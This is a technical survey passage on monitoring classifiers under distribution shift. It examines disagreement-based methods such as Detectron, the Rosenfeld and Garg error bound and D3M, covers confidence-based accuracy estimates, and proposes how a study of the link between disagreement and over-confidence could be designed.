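Detectron's disagreement rate depends on how long the critics train, so it can't be read as an error rate. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the difference in disagreement between new and familiar data peaked after about 50 training steps. With much more training, the critics learned to disagree on nearly everything, familiar or new.

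The disagreement rate is also not enough to determine whether the classifier is over- or under-confident. If a critic disagrees with the classifier on 60% of inputs, their mean accuracy is at most 0.70, but the classifier could be right on every input and the critic on only 40%. Unlike a model from an ordinary second training run, a critic is trained to differ from the classifier, so we can infer little about the classifier from the critic's mistakes.

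### An upper bound on the error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to estimate how high a classifier's error rate could be on new data. A classifier's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labels, so its error on new data is its error on familiar data plus the increase in this disagreement. We can't measure the increase without labels for the new data, but a critic might give us an upper bound on it.

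The critic's disagreement discrepancy, $\Delta$, is its rate of disagreement with the classifier on new data minus the rate on familiar data. Training makes $\Delta$ as large as possible. The method assumes that the true labels, treated as if they were another critic, would have a discrepancy no larger than this. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{new error} \le \text{familiar error} + \Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

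where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of familiar and new inputs. The last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 20% of new ones. The first two terms add up to 22%. With 10,000 familiar inputs, 2,000 new ones and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term adds 4.6 points, so the error rate on new inputs is at most about 27%. Some of the test sets had only 68 new inputs, which would raise the sampling term to 19 points.

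An unrestricted critic could agree with the classifier on all familiar inputs and disagree on all new ones, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear functions of the network's internal features or raw scores. They argue that the true labels are unlikely to be worse for the classifier than the worst simple critic, because nobody chose them to make it fail. This is plausible, but they point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so someone without labels can't check the assumption separately.

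The assumption is predictably less safe for networks trained to give familiar and new inputs similar internal features. A critic that uses these features can't easily agree with the classifier on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones, even if the classifier makes many errors. The bound based on raw scores held for 75% of shifts with these networks, compared with 99% with other networks.

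The next table excludes those networks. It covers shifts from 11 image collections and compares the bound with two confidence-based estimates of accuracy.

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy, in points | True error no higher than predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Share of inputs above a confidence threshold | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic's bound, from internal features | 28.1 | 100% |
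| Critic's bound, from raw scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| The same without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

### Which verdict the bound can give

An upper bound on error can prove that a classifier is under-confident on average, but not that it is over-confident, because it only gives a lower limit on accuracy. In the example above, accuracy is at least 0.73. If the classifier's mean confidence were 0.65, it would be under-confident by at least 8 percentage points on average. If its mean confidence were 0.95, we couldn't tell whether it was over- or under-confident, because its accuracy could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.

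The critic's bound limits accuracy from below, while plain disagreement limits it from above, so the two can be used together. Suppose two ordinary runs disagree on 20% of new inputs, and the critic's bound limits the error of each to 27%. Their mean accuracy then lies between 0.73 and 0.90. A mean confidence above 0.90 is too high and one below 0.73 is too low, but anything in between could be too high or too low. Only the lower limit on accuracy depends on the assumption about the critic.

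Over-confidence is the more common problem. The first row of the table shows this indirectly, because mean confidence, used as an estimate of accuracy, predicts too few errors exactly when a model is over-confident. This happened on 88% of the shifts, even though the researchers had used temperature scaling on familiar data. On those shifts, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 11.8 points. The figures imply that on the remaining 12%, it fell short by only about 2 points on average.

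A bound can prove under-confidence only when confidence falls short of accuracy by more than the bound's slack. The bound from raw scores was typically about 15 points too pessimistic, so it would rarely, if ever, have identified the few under-confident cases in these experiments.

### A flaw in the training losses

Both methods train a critic to disagree, but the number of disagreements changes in jumps, so the usual training methods can't optimize it directly. Researchers substitute a smooth loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are more than two classes, the losses used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

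The problem arises for inputs that occur in both familiar and new data. Suppose there are five classes, and an input that the classifier gets right counts half as much in the familiar part of the loss as in the new part. Disagreeing on it gains 1 on the new data and loses ½ on the familiar data, so the ideal critic disagrees. But Detectron's loss favors spreading probability evenly over the four other classes. The critic that minimizes this loss gives 1/3 to the classifier's class and 1/6 to each of the others, so it still predicts the classifier's class when it should disagree.

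With $K$ classes, this mistake occurs with Detectron's loss when the ratio of the familiar weight to the new weight is between $1/(K-1)$ and 1. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the lower end is $K/(2K-2)$. With five classes, the ranges start at 0.25 and 0.625, respectively. With two classes, both ranges are empty.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the probability of the classifier's class, without requiring the rest to be spread evenly. They state that it leads to the right critic for any number of classes, but the same example casts doubt on this. Under the new loss, the critic also gives the classifier's class a probability of 1/3, and the loss is the same however the critic divides the other 2/3. The critic disagrees if one class gets all of it, but agrees if each of the four other classes gets 1/6. One way to avoid this would be to count a disagreement whenever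 the classifier's class gets less than 1/2.

The new loss worked better in practice, finding a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A larger discrepancy raises the bound on error, which makes the bound safer but less useful for proving under-confidence. With either loss, the bounds still failed too often when the permitted failure rate $\delta$ was small. Some of the models tested were of a kind for which the assumption was already doubtful.

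The researchers repeated the heart-disease test with five grades of severity because the losses are equivalent when a model only distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. The table gives the alarm's AUROC for separating shifted batches from familiar ones over 500 repetitions.

| Patients per batch | Detectron's loss | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
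| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The new loss is clearly better for small batches, but the difference almost disappears with 50 patients. The flaw could have weakened Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, which has ten classes, but it doesn't affect the earlier results for heart disease and tissue slides, because both datasets have only two classes.

### D3M: an alarm without the training data

Detectron has to keep the training data and train new critics for every batch. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep patients' records for this purpose, and repeated training takes time. Nguyen and colleagues designed Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) to avoid both problems.

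D3M changes the last layer of the network so that it gives a bell curve for each class's raw score instead of a single number. Averaging the class probabilities over these curves gives the classifier's ordinary prediction. To create an alternative prediction for an input, D3M draws a score for each class from its curve, converts the scores to probabilities at a chosen temperature, and draws a class at random from these probabilities. It does this 5,000 times for a whole batch and records the highest rate of disagreement with the ordinary predictions.

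Before deployment, D3M repeats this procedure on 1,000 batches of familiar data. It later raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the highest rates from the familiar batches, for example 90% of them.

Nguyen and colleagues intend the random draws to approximate a search for the critic that disagrees most. But at a temperature of 1, which they used in all their experiments except the one with tissue slides, the draws measure the classifier's own confidence. If the classifier predicts survival with a confidence of 0.9, a randomly drawn class has a 0.1 probability of differing from this prediction. The average disagreement rate is therefore 1 minus mean confidence. D3M draws separately for each input, so the distribution of its highest disagreement rate also depends only on the confidences in the batch.

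For example, if the classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 50 inputs, the average disagreement rate is 10%, and the highest of 5,000 such rates is typically about 28%. If confidence falls to 0.8, the highest rate rises to about 42%. These figures are the same whether the classifier is always right or always wrong.

D3M is therefore mainly an alarm for falling confidence. It can detect a drop in accuracy if the classifier's confidence falls too, but it does not raise an alarm if confidence stays high and the classifier becomes over-confident. Kirsch and Gal had made a similar point about the disagreement equality.

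### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized, two-class version of D3M. This version finds the classifier that disagrees most with the deployed one, among all classifiers of a given type that do well on familiar data. The probability of a false alarm is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

The detection guarantee requires a number of new inputs roughly proportional to $1/(\xi - 2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\xi$ is how much some classifier in this group could increase its disagreement after the shift, and $\varepsilon$ is the deployed classifier's error on familiar data. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, $\xi$ must therefore exceed 20 percentage points for the formula to be useful. The idealized alarm also does little better than chance on some shifts, in which a classifier in the group disagrees more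 on the new data but the group's highest disagreement doesn't rise.

The false-alarm guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it defines harmful shifts broadly. A shift counts as harmful if at least one classifier that does well on familiar data disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data, even if the deployed classifier's accuracy doesn't fall. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that for very flexible types of model, most shifts meet this definition. An alarm might therefore not count as false even when the shift did no damage.

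A lemma in the paper fails to connect this definition with a real loss of accuracy, because no real shift can meet the lemma's condition. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between familiar and new inputs. That distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two fixed classifiers disagree are one such set, so their disagreement can't rise by more than $\kappa$.

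### How often D3M detected a shift

Nguyen and colleagues used the same three benchmarks as Detectron, with two classes for heart disease. The table shows detection rates averaged over ten runs.

| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
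| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

D3M is reliable with 200 inputs but erratic with small batches. On the heart disease data, the detection rate was lower with 20 patients than with 10, and the rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

The paper describes D3M as comparable to Detectron, but its comparison gives D3M an advantage. It allows D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while its figures for Detectron and the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. It also leaves out Detectron's entropy version, which detected the heart-disease shift in every batch of 50.

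The researchers chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rate on harmful shifts, which a hospital couldn't measure for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also kept only the runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could apply this filter, since it needs no labels or shifted data.

### Averaging confidence instead

If D3M mostly measures confidence, a simpler monitor could average the classifier's confidence. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the new data. This method needs only one model and estimates accuracy instead of just raising an alarm.

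The confidences also show how much a calibrated classifier's accuracy should vary by chance. For 200 independent predictions, each with a confidence of 0.9, the accuracy should usually lie between 0.86 and 0.94. Chance variation matters because operators often have only a few hundred new inputs at a time, but Kivimäki and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly tested more complicated estimators on thousands of inputs.

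They also report that in many cases, the error of this estimate was strongly linearly related to the calibration error. This is almost true by definition, because the estimate is wrong by exactly as much as the classifier is over- or under-confident on average. Average confidence can't reveal this error, because it is the quantity that needs checking.

Agreement between ordinary runs has the same weakness, except that its error comes from miscalibrated votes instead of miscalibrated probabilities. Comparing agreement with mean confidence is still useful, because if mean confidence is 0.90 and two runs agree on 85% of inputs, at least one of these estimates of accuracy must be wrong. But we can't tell which one without labels, and both could be wrong if the runs share many errors.

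Average confidence did badly in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, but those used only image networks corrected by temperature scaling. According to Kivimäki and colleagues, the common belief that covariate shift worsens calibration rests on evidence from this kind of model. They also note that average confidence did better for networks trained on artificially altered images, a method that tends to improve calibration. Its value as a monitor therefore depends on whether the classifier stays calibrated after a shift, and checking this usually requires some labelled examples.

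### Retrospective tests on hospital patients

The largest clinical test of D3M used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The classifier predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, based on about 900 features such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results from the first 48 hours. The study was retrospective, so the patients' outcomes were already known and no alarm reached a doctor.

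In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the classifier on patients admitted up to the middle of 2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, as a monitor should when a shift is harmless. The three benchmarks couldn't test this behaviour.

In the other experiment, they trained the classifier only on patients aged 18 to 52, then gradually mixed patients over 85 into the test data. The classifier's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew. With batches of 200 patients, D3M detected the larger shifts about as well as the best of the other methods.

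The difference in death rates between the two groups shows how the alarm could miss over-confidence. Within 14 days, 0.82% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.82% of the oldest. A classifier that predicted survival for everyone with a confidence of 0.99 would be almost perfectly calibrated for the younger patients but over-confident by 7 points for the oldest. Several such classifiers would never disagree, and D3M's disagreement rate would average 1% in both groups.

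The real classifier must have behaved differently. D3M ran at a temperature of 1 in this experiment, so its alarms mean that confidence was lower for the older patients. But Nguyen and colleagues compared the alarms with the loss of performance, not with calibration, so we don't know whether confidence fell far enough to keep the classifier calibrated.

The age shift was also artificial, since a hospital is unlikely to go from treating only patients under 53 to treating mostly patients over 85. The changes between 2018 and 2021 were real, but they did so little harm that the alarm had almost nothing to detect. The heart-disease and tissue-slide tests used real differences between hospitals, but they also relied on stored data with known labels. None of these experiments followed a monitor in live use, where staff would have to decide what to do about an alarm before they knew the patients'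 outcomes.

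## What a study of the link would have to measure

Jiang and colleagues asked for a "precise and exhaustive characterization" of when calibration and the disagreement equality hold. It would have to explain why, in their own experiments, the equality held noticeably less well when they trained simple networks on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than when they used only 2,000 training pictures. Their theorem doesn't predict this difference, because it doesn't specify when votes will be calibrated.

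A study could start with narrower claims. Without labels, the obvious estimate of a model's over-confidence is its mean confidence minus the rate at which it agrees with a second model. The true value is mean confidence minus accuracy, so the estimate is too low by the signed gap (error minus disagreement). The two halves of the open question then become claims that data could refute:

- Making models more over-confident, while changing nothing else, changes their disagreement by a predictable amount.
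- On new kinds of unlabelled data, mean confidence minus agreement matches the models' over-confidence to within a margin that the researchers state beforehand.

### Whose confidence

Both claims depend on which confidence the researchers use. Suppose there are two classes, and on every input 90% of the models predict one class and 10% the other, each with a confidence of 0.7. The majority is right 80% of the time.

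| Confidence | Stated value | How often right | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share | 0.90 | 0.80 | Over-confident by 0.10 |
| A single model's probability | 0.70 | 0.74 | Under-confident by 0.04 |
| Averaged probability | 0.66 | 0.80 | Under-confident by 0.14 |

Mean error is 26% and disagreement is 18%, so the signed gap is +8 points. Its sign gives the correct direction of miscalibration for the votes but not for the other two confidences. Two studies of the same models could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each reported only one type of confidence. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier evidence that ensembles are well calibrated mostly concerns averaged probabilities, not votes.

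### Direction as well as size

ECE and CACE don't show direction, which is one reason why it is hard to reconcile Schirmer and colleagues' finding that miscalibration blurs the agreement line with the contrary conclusion of *ODP-Bench*. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split calibration error into an over-confident and an under-confident part. For two classes, let $c$ be the confidence in the predicted class and $a$ the frequency with which that class is correct among inputs that receive the same probabilities. Then

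$$\text{over} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(c - a,\, 0)\bigr], \qquad \text{under} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(a - c,\, 0)\bigr].$$

The two parts add up to the whole calibration error, and subtracting the second from the first gives mean confidence minus accuracy.

Since $a$ is unknown, the method estimates it by fitting a curve to some of the labelled inputs. It uses the curve only to sort the remaining labelled inputs into those whose stated confidence is too high and those whose stated confidence is too low. The over-confident part is the sum of confidence minus correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) over the first group, divided by the number of all remaining inputs. The under-confident part is the sum of correctness minus confidence over the second group, divided by the same number. The method repeats this with different splits, so that each labelled input is used for both fitting and measuring,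 but never for both in the same split.

If the curve puts an input on the wrong side, the estimated total can only fall on average, so Berta and colleagues get a lower bound on the true error in expectation. In tests with realistic artificial labels, their default version typically recovered 84% of the true error for two-class models. Sorting predictions into bins tends to overestimate the error, because chance differences within bins count as miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually seem slightly over-confident in some bins and under-confident in others.

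An older definition gives very different answers. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) defines over-confidence as a model's mean confidence when it is wrong, and under-confidence as its mean doubt (1 minus confidence) when it is right. The definition comes from active learning, in which a model chooses which examples people should label. The table applies the older and newer definitions to the classifier from the first calibration example, which was under-confident when unsure and over-confident when sure, and to a calibrated classifier whose confidence is always 0.8.

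| | Calibrated classifier | Earlier classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-confident part (Berta and colleagues) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Under-confident part (Berta and colleagues) | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mean confidence when wrong (Wenger and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mean doubt when right (Wenger and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0 | 0.05 |

Under the older definition, the calibrated classifier is both over- and under-confident, and more over-confident than the classifier whose confidence is too high. Wenger and colleagues prove that if we weight over-confidence by how often the model is wrong and under-confidence by how often it is right, their difference can't exceed ECE. This weighted difference equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so the two definitions give the same overall direction.

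A study of disagreement should use the newer split, because mean doubt on correct predictions could rise with disagreement even in calibrated models. Hard inputs tend to make such models both less confident and more likely to disagree.

The newer split needs care when there are many classes, because Berta and colleagues then treat the predicted class as one option and all the others together as the second. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.4, the two-class formula would treat "all the others" as the favoured option and confuse overconfidence with underconfidence. Researchers can avoid this by always subtracting accuracy from the confidence in the predicted class. This matters for networks like those of Jiang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, which are right only about a third of the time and should often have confidences below 0.5 if they are even roughly calibrated.

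### Changing confidence and disagreement separately

A comparison of many existing models can't show whether over-confidence causes disagreement, because accuracy, training and network design all vary together. Two interventions would separate them. Temperature changes confidence without changing predictions, and the choice of training data changes disagreement without much effect on accuracy. One would expect the following results:

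| | Raise the temperature | Give each run its own training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary disagreement | No change | Rises |
| Over-confidence of a single model's probabilities | Falls | Little change |
| Over-confidence of vote shares | No change | Falls |
| Over-confidence of averaged probabilities | Falls | Falls |

The first column shows that the first claim is false for a single model's probabilities and the ordinary count of disagreements. The claim remains open for votes and for disagreement measured by divergence, where the effect of temperature depends on whether the models predict the same class.

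Jiang and colleagues provide half of the data needed for the second intervention. Training each CIFAR-100 network on its own images instead of shared ones raised disagreement by ten points and barely changed mean error. The ECE of the vote shares fell from 0.140 to 0.047. They didn't report the networks' own mean confidence. If it stayed the same, so did each network's over-confidence, but an estimate of it based on agreement would have risen by ten points.

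Two details could spoil these interventions. The separate training sets must be as large as the shared one, or accuracy will change too. Also, applying temperature to each model before averaging can change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose three models give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.35. Their average is 0.53, so the ensemble predicts A. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.99, 0.22 and 0.22. Their average is 0.48, so the ensemble predicts B. Applying the temperature to the average avoids this.

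### A baseline for difficulty

Disagreement may predict errors because some inputs are hard to predict by any method. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested this with asset forecasts. Ten configurations of Google's Gemini models, grouped into seven "advisors", had predicted the next quarter's returns for 232 assets in each of four batches. Ramdowar sorted the 928 outcomes by how much the advisors disagreed, then compared the error of their average forecast, in percentage points, with the error of forecasting no price change.

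| Disagreement | Advisors' mean error | Error of the no-change forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisors' error doubles from the top row to the bottom, but so does the error of a forecast that ignores them, so the doubling is weaker evidence than it seems that disagreement reveals unreliable forecasts. Low past volatility, which anyone can calculate from old prices, picked out easier cases than agreement did. The quarter of assets with the lowest volatility had a mean error of 7.97 points, although this advantage almost vanished without the first batch.

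The two columns are similar partly because half of the advisors' average forecasts were within 3.16 points of zero, and for such forecasts the two errors can't differ by more than 3.16 points. The study also concerns numerical forecasts instead of classes, covers only four overlapping periods, and was not preregistered. Its author founded the company that runs the forecasting system. The study is more useful as a model for a test than as evidence about classifiers.

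For classifiers, an old or very simple classifier outside the ensemble could play the role of the no-change forecast. If disagreement within the ensemble predicts that classifier's errors as well as it predicts the ensemble's own, disagreement mainly measures how difficult the inputs are. To test whether disagreement reveals over-confidence, researchers could compare whole collections of inputs on which the models have similar mean confidence. If accuracy is consistently lower in the collections with more disagreement, disagreement gives information about accuracy that mean confidence does not. Sorting individual inputs by disagreement would not be a fair test, because even calibrated models are over-confident on the inputs where they disagree.

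Predictions of direction also need a baseline. Ramdowar compared the advisors' average with a rule that always predicts a rise. The rule was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the advisors. In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, someone who always answered "over-confident" would have been right on 88% of shifts without running a second model.

A study should also fix its rule for combining predictions in advance, because the rule can affect whether agreement appears informative. When at least six of the seven advisors agreed on a direction, the direction of their average forecast was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when fewer agreed. When Ramdowar used the most common direction instead of the average, accuracy with less agreement rose to 54.3%, and the advantage of agreement disappeared.

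### Shifts that played no part in fitting the relation

A relation between disagreement and over-confidence is useful for monitoring only if it holds on kinds of shift that researchers did not use to find it. A good test would fit the relation on data without fog, check whether it holds on fog, and then do the same for every other kind of shift. Fitting it on mild fog and testing it on heavy fog would be too easy, because both are the same kind of shift.

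A study should also separate changes in the world from faults in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening might fall because customers are listening less, and such customers are more likely to leave. It might also fall because the software fails to match customers with their listening records and enters zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

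The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the classifier's F1-score, which combines the share of predicted departures that were real with the share of real departures that the classifier caught. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled past customers who resemble the current ones, so it assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport matches current records with labelled past records and copies their labels, so it assumes only the recording has changed. The table shows each method's mean error.

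| Cause of the lower activity | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate.

Leest and colleagues did not test disagreement, but disagreement has the same problem. In the data, an active customer whose records are missing looks just like a customer who has stopped listening. Several models might agree that both will leave, and be wrong only about the first. A study that mixed these two causes of apparent inactivity could find an average relation between disagreement and calibration that holds for neither.

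A study could copy the design of their main experiments, which use real data sets where the population differs between two groups of inputs. The experiments vary the share of the second group, then add known faults such as missing fields, failed matches and out-of-date records. Because the labels are available, researchers could measure disagreement, accuracy and both parts of the calibration error for each combination. They could then fit the relation on some populations and faults and test it on others.

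### How many labels it takes

To measure an error rate $e$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e\,(1-e)}{m^2}$$

labels. An error rate near 0.30 and a margin of 3 points require about 900. The table uses the exact figures for the networks of Jiang and colleagues that differed only in their starting values, with the signed gap as the margin.

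| Pictures | Error rate | Signed gap, in points | Labels for a margin equal to the gap | Labels for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.337 | 3.0 | 950 | 1,950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.681 | 8.65 | 110 | 230 |

The figures in the last column are about twice as high because a sample whose margin of error equals the gap would detect the gap only half the time. All these figures are for one network and one collection of pictures. A study with 20 shifts would need this many labels for each shift, and several times more to measure over-confidence separately at each level of confidence. Berta and colleagues' test sets had between 915 and 10,177 labelled inputs.

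Computing the signed gap and over-confidence from the same labels can create a relation between them where none exists. If a sample happens to contain unusually many errors, both measured values rise, because both include the measured error rate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show how large this effect can be. They studied language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct and state a probability for each. They tested whether a difference in the share of correct answers between two kinds of task predicts that a correction fitted on one will fail on the other. The correlation was 0.44 when the predictor and the outcome shared labels, 0.25 when they used separate labels, and 0.09 on answers from a second model.

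### Labels with and without disagreement

Someone who can label even a few new inputs can measure over-confidence directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. Over-confidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, and mean confidence requires no labels, so measuring over-confidence takes no more labels than measuring accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.90, about 140 labels are enough to estimate over-confidence to within five percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

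Average disagreement can estimate the error rate more accurately than a very small labeled sample. On CIFAR-10, the signed gap between average disagreement and the error rate is 3 points, and an estimate from labeling randomly chosen examples typically misses by more than that until there are about 250 labels. On CIFAR-100, the break-even point is about 30 labels. For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, disagreement was off by 46 points, so two labels are enough to do better.

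Combining the two can save labels without assuming that disagreement equals error. With two classes, exactly one of two models is wrong wherever they disagree, so their mean error there is one half. All the labels can therefore be used to find shared errors on inputs where the models agree. The table shows how many labels it takes to measure the mean error of two models to within 2 points, assuming the disagreement rate is already known from a large unlabelled sample.

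| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 10% | 10% |
| Shared errors | 5% | 20% |
| Mean error | 10% | 25% |
| Labels, chosen at random | 620 | 1,560 |
| Labels, only where the models agree | 410 | 1,340 |

Using disagreement reduces the number of labels needed by about a third in the first case but only a seventh in the second, where over-confidence is more likely to be a problem. If only the first model is in use, the reductions are at most 27% and 4%, because someone must also find out which model is right when the two disagree. A decisive study should therefore plot accuracy against the number of labels for three estimates: one from disagreement alone, one from labels alone, and one from both.

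Labels can also correct confidence directly. When Afrin and Shihab chose a temperature using 16 labels from the new kind of task, it made the judges' probabilities worse in 9% of cases, compared with 13% for a temperature from the old task. Platt scaling, which adjusts scores with two numbers instead of one, made them worse in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task. Comparing the new labels only with Platt scaling would therefore overstate their benefit.

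The judges were also easy to improve. Their average Brier score, the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, was 0.414. The 16 labels lowered it to about 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 0.5. A study should compare any method that corrects confidence by disagreement with that same baseline.

### Results that would count against the link

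The second claim has to name the shifts it covers, because no method can succeed on all of them without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that every method without labels has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in some situation. A single failure would refute a claim about all shifts, but not one limited to, for example, new hospitals with working equipment and the same definition of disease.

Suppose the researchers make a limited claim, with a promised margin of three points. The claim would fail if the signed gap often exceeded three points on shifts of the specified kind that they had not used in the fit. It would also fail in practice if the estimate gave the right direction no more often than always answering "over-confident", or if adding disagreement to 100 labels did not make the estimate more accurate.

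A high correlation between disagreement and over-confidence would not be enough to show that disagreement reveals it. Both can rise as a distribution shift becomes more severe, and a correlation doesn't show where over-confidence begins. If disagreement rises from 10% to 20% while confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the models may have stayed calibrated.
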